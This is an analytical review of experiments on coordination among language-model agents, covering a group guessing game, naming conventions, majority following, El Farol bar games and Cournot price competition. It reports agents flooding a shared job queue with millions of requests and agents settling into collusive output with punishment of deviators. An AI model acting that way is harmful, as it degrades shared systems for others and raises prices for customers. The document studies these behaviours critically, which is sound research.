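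*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is the deviation of agent *k*, and the sum is over all agents. A positive score suggests synergy. But if ten agents move up and down in perfect step, the group's current error gives 1 bit of information about its next error, each agent's deviation gives the same bit, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula subtracts the shared bit ten times, so a negative score does not rule out synergy. Riedl and Rosas add that a positive score can also mislead, because when the terms for individual agents are close to zero, it reflects only how predictable the group's error is.

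Two further measures use groups of three agents. Triplet information is how much information the three agents' current levels jointly provide about the next group error. Triplet gain is that amount minus what the most informative pair provides. Three agents that always move together could have triplet information of 1 bit but a gain of 0, because any two of them provide the same information as all three. If the next error depended on an XOR of all three levels, no pair would provide any information, and both measures would be 1 bit. A positive gain therefore requires information that no pair provides, whereas high triplet information can come from redundancy.

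### Separating roles from rhythm

Short records produce spurious information, so Riedl checks each score against shuffled records. Swapping the agents' identities within each round leaves every group sum unchanged but removes any lasting difference between agents, such as one always guessing 4 and another always guessing 7.

In another method, used for the corrected scores, Riedl cuts the game into blocks of two rounds, shuffles the blocks in the same order for all agents, and subtracts the median shuffled score from the real one. A group that strictly alternates between too high and too low looks the same after this shuffle, so simple oscillation does not produce a positive corrected score.

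A mixed model, a regression that separates common from individual variation, provides a check without information theory. It describes each agent's deviation as

group average + round effect + agent effect + agent's trend + noise

The round effect accounts for changes that all agents share. Riedl first tests whether adding a constant effect for each agent improves the fit, to detect agents that persistently guess high or low. A second test checks whether adding individual trends improves the fit further, to detect agents that change at different speeds. A group counts as differentiated if either test gives a *p*-value below 0.05, so as many as 10% of groups could be counted as differentiated by chance. The model can detect lasting differences between agents, but it does not test whether those differences complement one another.

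The information measures need far more data than one game provides. With two levels, a pair has four possible current states and four possible next states, which makes 16 combinations, and with three levels there are 81. A game of 15 rounds contains only 14 transitions between rounds. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy is calculated by subtracting several large estimates, so the errors in those estimates accumulate, and that small samples inflate the result. Riedl reduces this problem by applying statistical corrections and pooling hundreds of games, but the results then depend heavily on which correction is used.

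### Where the synergy appeared

The table shows *p*-values for whether the typical corrected score in each condition was above zero. Small values are evidence that it was.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus parts, time trends removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pair synergy, three levels, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
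| Pair synergy, three levels, simulated binary search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Triplet information, time trends removed | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

All three conditions showed synergy on the whole-minus-parts score, with the strongest evidence in the plain groups. Results for pair synergy with two levels were similar, with clear evidence in the plain and persona conditions and marginal evidence under theory of mind (*p* = 0.099). In a separate web summary, Riedl describes both measures as significantly elevated under theory of mind, but the paper's main tests suggest the opposite.

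With three levels, the ranking depends on what the analyst removes. Removing each agent's linear trend leaves synergy only in the plain and persona groups, while removing the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a simple binary search leaves it only in the theory-of-mind groups. Riedl considers the binary-search comparison stricter, because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently, and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' missing effect in the linear-trend test to sparse data. This is reasonable, but it also means that much of the synergy in the plain and persona groups may come from the search procedure in the prompt.

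Individual games give little support to the whole-minus-parts result. Only about 3.5% of them had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling the games with Fisher's method, which combines many *p*-values into one. The combined *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ for GPT-4.1. For Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of games had a *p*-value below 0.05, and the combined *p*-value was 1.

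The conditions differed much more clearly in triplet information, which was close to zero in the plain and persona groups and well above zero with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl interprets the higher value as alignment on the group's goal, since the three agents' behaviour predicts the group's error. However, triplet gain was around zero in both persona conditions, so pairs of agents already provided nearly all of this information. Riedl describes this group state as robust but "informationally redundant". The clearest effect of the theory-of-mind prompt was therefore closer alignment, and the evidence that it increased synergy is weaker.

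An error can also be predictable without being small. In the follow-up games with other models, the pooled test for triplet information was significant for Llama 3.1 8B, which usually failed, but gave *p* = 1 for Alibaba's Qwen3, which usually succeeded.

Using a mixed model, Riedl found lasting differences between agents in more groups with personas than without, and in still more when the prompt also included theory of mind, as expected. Differences in how quickly agents changed their guesses explain some of this, but there were also stable differences in level. Riedl attributes the differentiation in the plain condition to random variation and temporary drift.

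### Whether the structure helped

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the theory-of-mind prompt did not measurably improve the performance of GPT-4.1 groups, even if it changed their structure.

Riedl also tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted success. Neither did alone, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). The link between synergy and success was stronger in groups with more redundancy, which fits the idea that agents need both a common goal and different contributions. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds, because a game ends when the group succeeds and slower groups would otherwise have longer to develop patterns. About 23% of games ended too early to measure, so the analysis reweights the rest to compensate. The link is still a correlation, because Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amount of synergy.

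A mediation analysis then estimated how much the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was about 3.4 percentage points (95% interval from roughly 0 to 7, *p* = 0.053), which is marginal evidence for a small effect. The analysis relies on synergy in the early rounds, but over complete games the theory-of-mind condition had the fewest groups with significant pair synergy (18%, against 37% in the plain condition and 44% with personas).

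### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models, with 100 games per condition:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, persona and theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Differentiated groups, plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
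| Differentiated groups, persona | 92% | 77% | 77% | 94% |
| Differentiated groups, persona and theory of mind | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |

Personas raised the success rate of every model. With 100 games per condition, the gains of 15 points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the Llama models' gains could be. Adding the theory-of-mind prompt, which asks agents to think about one another, to the personas lowered success in three of the four models and raised it by only two points in Llama 70B. These results give no evidence that the prompt helps agents more than personas alone.

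Lasting differences between agents were not enough for most Llama 8B groups to succeed. At least 80% of the groups counted as differentiated in every condition, yet most failed. They typically overcorrected, alternating between guesses that were too high and too low. The evidence for synergy was also patchy. Pooled pair synergy was significant, but the corrected pair scores were clearly above zero only with personas. The corrected whole-minus-parts score was clearly above zero only without personas.

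Qwen3 agents had a different problem, which was that they could reason endlessly once the group's feedback conflicted with their own search. Some noted that 8 was too low and 9 too high, failed to see that the others' guesses might have changed, and kept rereading the instructions. Some could not reconcile guessing the midpoint with adjusting to the group. Others tried to work out what the rest were guessing but lacked the information to do so. Many correctly recognised that the group was oscillating but still could not stop deliberating. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

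Riedl reduced the looping by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. This hand-designed heuristic directly affects the task, because agents that repeat their guesses give the others a steadier total to adjust to. Many of the students in large groups also repeated their guesses near the target. Qwen3's success rates therefore reflect help that the other models did not receive.

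Other studies find that reasoning about partners has mixed effects, as it did in the silent one-shot games. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents coordinate worse when they reason about each other to different depths, because one then reasons too much or too little about the other. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that such reasoning could improve resource allocation but could also confuse agents, especially weaker models.

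### Agents that keep changing their guesses

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares people with two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in this game. The agents played with the same group sizes and targets as the students, and each agent kept a record of its earlier games. The prompts did not tell agents to use binary search.

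Large groups of agents sometimes did about as well as people. With directional feedback, students in groups of ten or more solved 35% of their 20 games, while groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step solved 45%. The average number of rounds is harder to compare because two papers report different averages for the same human sessions. For small groups with directional feedback, Maini and colleagues give 9.29 rounds, while Roberts and Goldstone reported 6.78.

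The agents played very differently from the students, changing their guesses in most rounds even when close to the target. In games that revealed the size of the error, no agent kept the same number throughout, but 4% of students in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones did. This left their groups with fewer people to coordinate.

The agents also overcorrected. If a group is 20 above the target, the ideal response is to cut the total by 20. Based on the average slopes Maini and colleagues estimated, students would cut it by about 15 and agents by about 28. Students needed fewer rounds as they gained experience, while the agents showed little or no consistent improvement over successive games.

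Mixing different models made the agents more varied but no better at the task. In small groups that were told the size of the error, mixed teams solved 13.6% of games, compared with 41% to 70% for single-model teams under the same prompt.

Holding still did help once the researchers trained a model to do it. They rewarded Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller Alibaba model, for repeating its previous guess and giving a coherent reason based on the group. The chance that an agent kept its guess rose from near 0 to near 100% during training. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, which makes sense because a group in which everyone holds still can't change its total. Since the researchers rewarded repeated guesses directly, the result is evidence that steadier play helps, but not that agents discover it unaided.

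### How much the personas supplied

Riedl's agents differed from the start because each had a persona, and the prompts repeated these personas in every round. Some of the persistence in the agents' behaviour therefore came from the prompts. The agents often drew on their invented lives when reasoning. One, for example, cited its experience of corralling cattle as a reason to start near the middle.

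But the personas did not specify who should guess high or low. Riedl drew ten personas for each group from a set of 20 and found no significant effect of particular personas on success (*p* = 0.239). More diverse groups were not significantly more successful either (*p* = 0.403). The personas may have served mainly to tell the agents apart, like the labels A0 and A1 in DivvyBench. Groups with arbitrary labels instead of personas would test that explanation, but the experiment did not include any.

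Lasting differences also appeared without personas, in 64% to 89% of the plain groups of the four additional models. The agents' private histories are a likely source. An agent that happens to guess 7 while the others guess 6 will see a different record in the next round, which can lead it to guess differently again. These chance differences meet the requirement that nobody specified them in advance, but in Llama 8B they seldom divided the task usefully.

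With the theory-of-mind prompt, someone who had read only the instructions could predict that agents would look for higher and lower roles to fill, but not which agent would fill each role, because the allocation came from the agents.

Maini and colleagues told agents without personas to develop a consistent role that differed from the others', and also showed them the group's total. These changes increased the number of rounds in five of six comparisons across three models and two kinds of feedback. They were tested only in groups of two or three, where roles may help little. Students in groups of that size reacted more alike as they gained experience.

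## Large populations that repeatedly match or avoid one another

Over many rounds, copies of one model could learn to agree faster, or learn to differ despite starting out the same.

### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and gain by choosing the same arbitrary word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with populations of 24 copies of one model. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

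At each step, a program draws two agents at random. Each picks one of ten letters, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they differ. The letters appear in a new random order each time. An agent's prompt shows its last five meetings, including both players' choices and the points it earned. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama.

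The prompt incorrectly described the game to each agent as 100 rounds with a single partner, and it never mentioned a population. The agents therefore had a reason to match their partner, but no instruction to find a letter that everyone would use.

The agents still settled on a shared letter. Random choice from ten letters would produce a match 10% of the time, and early meetings seldom succeeded. By round 15, counted across the whole population, all the agents used the same letter, except in populations of Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds. Populations choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

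The agents reached this agreement through play, because they started with different letters and converged only as results accumulated. Doing so required little reasoning. The agents had to answer before giving a reason, and a limit of six tokens (word fragments) left no room for one. A simple mathematical model also produces a similar curve. In it, each agent keeps a list of words it has heard, and when a word succeeds, both partners discard all the others.

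### Why the same letter keeps winning

When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A, because the agents, all copies of the same model, already strongly preferred it before they interacted. If the letters were interchangeable to them, each should win about equally often.

Ashery and colleagues then offered only Q and M, between which agents with an empty memory had no significant preference. They also tested how firmly a population held to its letter, by adding committed agents that always played the other one:

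| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Luck could explain Claude's result but not the Llama results. A fair coin flipped 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

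Llama 3.1's reactions to different histories explain how M wins. After a first match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a first mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. But if both partners switch, they swap letters, like the players in the hidden-lever game, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Those numbers change only when one partner switches and the other does not.

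When an M player and a Q player clash after one successful meeting each, the M player keeps M with probability 0.159 and the Q player keeps Q with probability 0.064. M therefore gains an agent after about 15% of such clashes and Q after about 5%, and over many meetings this difference shifts the population to M.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among individually unbiased agents. The agents were unbiased in their first choices, but the copies already shared a lopsided way of reacting to results, which a test with an empty memory could not detect. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) also developed a lean by its second meeting, so instruction tuning is not the only source.

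The zero in the table is the clearest sign of a shared bias. The researchers started Llama 3.1 populations with every agent using Q and remembering only successes with Q. The agents still switched to M, even though everyone using Q is a Nash equilibrium, in which all agents earn the maximum and any agent that switched alone would lose points.

Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Claude's threshold was close, at 21% for both letters, but Llama 2 needed a committed majority to overturn the letter M. Llama 3's low thresholds are not directly comparable with the others because its agents remembered only three meetings and its populations were twice as large.

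### Following the majority

Agents can also agree without memory or reward. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

The agents start evenly split between two meaningless opinions, labelled k and z. One randomly chosen agent at a time sees a list of all the others' current opinions and replies with the opinion it wants to support. The prompt does not ask it to agree with anyone. The program swaps the labels at random, which cancels any mild preference for one letter.

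For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent supports the first opinion approximately follows one formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, which is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. An agent then supports that opinion with probability 50% if *β* is 0, 60% if *β* is 1 and 77% if *β* is 3.

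At *β* = 1, agents follow a small majority in proportion to its size, so the majority tends to stay the same size. It grows when *β* is above 1, because agents follow it more than proportionally, and shrinks when *β* is below 1.

A growing lead for one option does not guarantee full agreement. Even when everyone agrees, the next agent to choose dissents with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). If each of *N* agents chooses once, about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) will dissent, and this number is below one only when the force *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*. The required force is therefore about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force weakens as the group grows, so at some size it falls below the level required for full agreement.

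That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Fifty agents choosing by coin toss would all agree about once in 560 trillion attempts.

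There is less evidence for very large groups, since the average time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. But Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, a ScienceAlert report on the study, that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only saw a stream of simple choices.

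The agents had no memory and received no rewards, so they could not have learned to follow the majority during the experiment. Every copy had that tendency from the start, and chance determined which opinion won. In the Llama naming games, by contrast, the agents needed experience to agree, and a shared bias usually determined which name won. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) reproduced De Marzo and colleagues' game after replacing each language model with a simple rule fitted to its answers, which also suggests that a fixed reaction to the list is enough to produce agreement.

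### The El Farol bar problem

A tendency to follow the majority is a handicap in games where the majority loses. The economist Brian Arthur posed the best-known game of this kind in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol*, by Challet, Marsili and Ottino, analyses a version in which 100 people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. They know the past attendance, and they enjoy the evening only if the bar is not too crowded.

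A forecast that everyone shares and acts on will be wrong, however good the forecasting method. If all 100 people expect the bar to be crowded, they stay at home and it is empty. If they all expect free seats, they all go and it is packed.

Suppose that going earns 1 point if at most 60 people attend and loses 1 point otherwise, while staying at home earns 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each person goes with a probability of about 0.6. Half the time, the other 99 people leave room for one more, so going and staying at home have the same expected payoff. Attendance averages about 60 but typically varies by about five either way, and the bar is overcrowded in a little under half of weeks. Everyone's average payoff is 0, the same as if they all stayed at home.

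The group does much better if the same 60 people go every week and the other 40 never do. The 60 regulars earn a point each, and none would gain by staying at home. Anyone else who went would be the 61st person and lose a point, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It would also be a form of role specialisation, since the two groups together fill the bar without crowding it. However, it is unfair to the 40 who stay at home. There are also more than 10²⁸ ways to choose the 60 regulars, so identical agents face a much larger version of the symmetry-breaking problem.

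Challet and colleagues show that agents with no intelligence can produce an average attendance near 60, so that average is weak evidence of coordination. A more demanding test is whether attendance fluctuates less than it would if people went at random.

Simple adaptive agents can pass or fail this test. In the minority game, a simplified El Farol problem, an odd number of agents choose between two sides and the smaller side wins. Each agent receives a few fixed, randomly drawn rules for choosing a side based on which sides won recently, and it uses the rule with the best record. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, explains that the result depends on how many different recent histories the agents can distinguish. When there are very few histories relative to the number of agents, attendance on each side fluctuates much more than if the agents tossed coins. When there are about half as many histories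 as agents, it fluctuates less than with coin tosses, and with many more histories it approaches the random level.

Even the successful groups had outside help, since the designers gave the agents different rules. Learning from rewards can also work. *Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (2018) reports that agents using Q-learning, which updates an action's estimated value after each reward, organised themselves to allocate resources efficiently. Language-model agents, however, usually keep the same weights throughout a game, so they can adapt only through what they read.

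### Twenty agents around a bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, set the game on a grid with a bar in the middle and placed 20 GPT-4o agents on it at random. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to agents nearby, and write a short memory for its next prompt.

The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only the agents inside were told that it was uncomfortable. The prompt did not state a goal, give the threshold of 12 or say that bars are enjoyable, but the agents went anyway and often invited others to join them.

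In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above 12, so the bar was usually too crowded by its own standard. Takata and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium in which agents accept a "good enough" result.

The study has no random baseline, but one is easy to calculate. If 20 agents each independently spent 60% of their time in the bar, attendance would average 12, typically vary by about two, and reach the uncomfortable level 60% of the time. The agents' average attendance is therefore not evidence of coordination. A fair comparison of the fluctuations must account for movement, because agents that walk one square at a time cannot fill or empty the bar as quickly as agents whose locations are chosen independently at random at each step.

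Agents inside the bar did respond to crowding, choosing "stay" for 76.5% of their actions when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Outside, the share rose from 39.0% to 81.2%, which Takata and colleagues attribute to agents waiting for space. But agents outside received no crowding signal and could not hear those inside, although some may have remembered leaving a crowded bar. Crowding came later in the runs, so the agents outside may instead have settled there by then.

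Some agents also seemed to take on roles. Some stayed outside until the end, and in one run an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar, saying it wanted to make room. Agents that stayed when the bar first became crowded had been inside longer than those that left, so chance differences in history may have affected later behaviour. This is weak evidence of roles, because the altruistic agent was a single case and the study did not test whether the agents differed more than they would by chance.

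Part of this pattern came from ideas the copies already had in common before the simulation began. The agents usually gathered in groups before the bar filled up, but not when the researchers replaced the bar with a library. Feedback then limited the crowd, but there is little evidence that the agents learned to take turns or to divide into those who regularly went and those who stayed away.

### Three or four agents and a small bar

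Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, compared language models with random choice. In each round, every agent in a group of three or four decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and the resource was not overloaded, or if it did not request one and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

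The agents knew the size of the group, the capacity and the attendance in recent rounds, but could not communicate. Most also had a persona, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". The study covered 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

When four agents shared a resource with two places, groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. If each agent had decided by a fair coin flip, the rate would be 31.25%.

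The coins are a good standard for an operator who wants to prevent overloads, but self-interested players would not behave like them. In the mixed equilibrium for these payoffs, each player goes about 65% of the time, and the group overloads the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overload it at close to that rate, and only the larger models do clearly worse. The game also has an equilibrium in which three agents always go, one always stays away, and the resource is overloaded every round. The three lose each time, but none of them would gain by staying away alone, because that would end the overload and the agent that stayed away would still lose.

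The finding that larger models do worse is tentative. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in several ways besides model size, including the personas and the method of adding randomness. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. Overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, and each involves at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But they also report that 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents belonged to a type that took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average.

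That type is one of three into which Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents from all the runs:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they went | Average longest wait for a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

Mori and Johnson call these types "tribes", but they are statistical groupings of agents from separate runs, and the agents never formed alliances. The researchers also set the sorting method to find three types. Conservative agents resemble El Farol's stayers, but agents that nearly always go and seldom get a place do not fit a useful division of labour.

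Much of the difference came from the personas. Optimists became Opportunistic 73% of the time, and risk-averse agents became Conservative 58% of the time. When all three members of a group had the same persona and there was one place, the overload rate was 25% for risk-averse agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. If each agent decided by a fair coin flip, which is the mixed equilibrium in this version, the rate would be 50%.

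Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes agents move together and causes overloads. Their own measure gives this little support in the single-persona groups, where the agents' moves were almost uncorrelated. A shared tendency to go is enough to explain the optimists' result. Three independent agents that each went 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds. Feedback did not correct this tendency, even after many rounds of losses.

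### When agents see more of one another

The agents might divide up better if they could see who usually goes. Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* by varying how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. They used ten copies of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5 7B over 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stayed home always scored 1.

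The table compares the group's total payoff, in which later rounds count slightly less, with what other ways of playing would earn on average under the same rules:

| Behaviour | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| The same six always go, the other four never do | 821 |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 510 |
| Language-model agents that see only the group's attendance | 192 |
| Mixed equilibrium, with each going about 71% of the time | 128 |
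| Everyone stays at home | 128 |
| Language-model agents that see all the others' past choices | 125 |

The agents did far worse than coin tossers without the extra information, and even worse with it. An agent tended to do the opposite of what the agents it observed had just done. That is sensible for one agent, but when ten copies see the same full bar and all stay home, they fail in the same way as a group that shares a forecast.

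The coin tossers' payoff is not stable either. An agent that always went would earn about 7 per round against nine coin tossers, instead of the 1 it would earn at home, so self-interested players would go more often until the advantage disappeared. With full information, the agents earned about the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but that alone does not show that they were playing the equilibrium, because staying at home earns the same.

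The prompt also contributed to the crowding. It included the statement that going was "usually the better choice", and Ilami and Heydari chose the wording and capacity after pilot runs so that attendance would swing up and down. The result is good evidence that more information can hurt such a group, but weaker evidence of how the agents would behave without being encouraged to go.

### A flooded job queue

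An agent that can make unlimited requests can do more damage than one that only chooses whether to go to a bar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

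These totals do not show how many jobs the system could have accepted, so there is no exact random baseline to compare them with. Randomness could still have helped, because the requests would have spread out if each agent had waited a random time after a rejection. Cigler and Faltings's radio agents use chance in a similar way to stop colliding.

Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity among similar agents, but the incentives could also explain it. If every request has the same chance of success, an agent that doubles its rate nearly doubles its share of the accepted jobs, as long as its share is small. Every agent then has a reason to send more requests, and an agent that slowed down alone would get fewer jobs. Even quite different agents could therefore flood the system, and this could be an equilibrium even though it ruins the system for all of them. Running the experiment with a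 mixture of models would help separate the two explanations.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

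## Simulated firms that set prices and quantities

Competing firms face much the same temptation as the agents that flooded the job queue, since each gains by selling more, but all of them earn less when everyone does. In a market, though, customers pay higher prices when firms hold back.

### A quantity game for two firms

In a Cournot game, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and their combined output determines the price. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output of two firms, and each unit costs 10 to make. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, firm 1 earns

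*q*₁(90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

This profit is highest when *q*₁ = (90 − *q*₂)/2, which is firm 1's best response, its most profitable reply to firm 2's output.

| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Collusion | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Firm 1 deviates | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |

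In a single round, collusion is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn about 127 more by raising its output to 33.75. It can be one if the game repeats. Suppose both firms make 22.5 until one of them deviates, and then both make 30 in every later round. A deviating firm gains about 127 once and loses 112.5 in each round that follows. If the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, the firm can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) further rounds. Deviating is unprofitable if *δ* is at least 9/17, or about 53%. The threat to make 30 is credible, because once each firm expects the other to make 30, neither gains by making anything else.

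Making 30 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many outcomes in between. Agents that don't make 30 may therefore still be playing strategically, but at a different equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory describes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a particular pair will reach. A known final round weakens collusion because nothing deters a firm from deviating at the end. Firms that foresee this have no reason to collude in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

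### Habit, imitation and punishment

Low output alone does not show that agents follow such a strategy. Two copies of a model might both produce 22.5 because the model tends to pick that quantity, or because one imitates the other. Researchers can test for the strategy by forcing one firm to deviate and checking whether the other punishes it by reducing its profit by more than it gained. If the other firm does not respond, a self-interested rival could earn the extra 127 in every round.

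A firm that only imitates its rival can pass this test by accident. Suppose a firm always repeats its rival's last quantity. If the rival produces 33.75 once and then returns to 22.5, it gains about 127 in the first round but loses about 253 in the next, when the firm copies the 33.75. To rule out copying, researchers need a response that copying would not produce, such as a punishment that lasts longer than the deviation did, or cooperation that stops in the final round, when no later profits are at stake.

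### Agents that choose quantities

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran a forced deviation of this kind in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games, a Cournot game and one in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Behaviour depended heavily on the prompt:

| What the prompt asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| The highest profit in this round only | Play converged to the Nash equilibrium |
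| The highest total profit over all rounds | Agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves |
| Profit, with no information about the number of rounds | Unstable play |
| The highest total profit, with advice on cooperating | Agents cooperated |

The printed example of the advice comes from the resource game, where two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 earn 0.5 each at the Nash equilibrium, where both bid 0.5, and 0.9 each if both bid 0.1. The prompt instructed agents to establish a state of low bids, signal this by bidding low, and punish exploitation with a high bid. This hand-designed heuristic contains the whole collusive strategy, so the cooperation that followed was not emergent.

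The Cournot game is the worked example with every quantity divided by six, so multiplying its quantities by six converts them back. In one run, both agents started by producing 30 units. One cut its output to 24 in the second round and then to 22.5. The other followed, and both produced 22.5 from the fifth round on. It is unclear whether these agents had received the advice on cooperation.

Yao and colleagues then took control of one firm and raised its output to 33.75. The other agent responded by producing 30, then returned to 22.5 when the researchers cut the first firm's output to 15. If a firm raised its output to 33.75 one round before the other responded, and stayed there, it would lose about 127 in the next round against an output of 30. That loss would exactly cancel its gain from deviating, so a second round of punishment would be needed to make deviating a loss overall.

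The end of the game gives better evidence against simple copying. In the ninth of ten rounds, one agent raised its output to 27 while its rival still made 22.5. In the last round, an agent made 31.5, the exact best response to 27. The agents apparently cooperated only while doing so could protect later profits. However, Yao and colleagues mostly describe single runs without saying how many they ran, so it is unclear how typical these were.

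In games with more than two players, the agents cooperated if they could see each other's choices but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total alone, but it cannot tell who deviated.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave agents less advice in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*. In the prompt, they told agents to maximize profit and encouraged them to explore, but did not mention collusion, punishment or the type of opponent. In each period, a firm chose its output and how much to invest in reducing its costs. Each agent saw its own record and the market totals, and could leave itself notes.

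OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played its Nash strategy, and in all three against a program that played its best response to the previous period. Against another GPT-4 agent, it produced less than the equilibrium quantity. In nine runs of 300 periods, prices near the end averaged between 110% and more than 180% of the Nash price. Output did not settle at its Nash level, but investment stayed close to its own.

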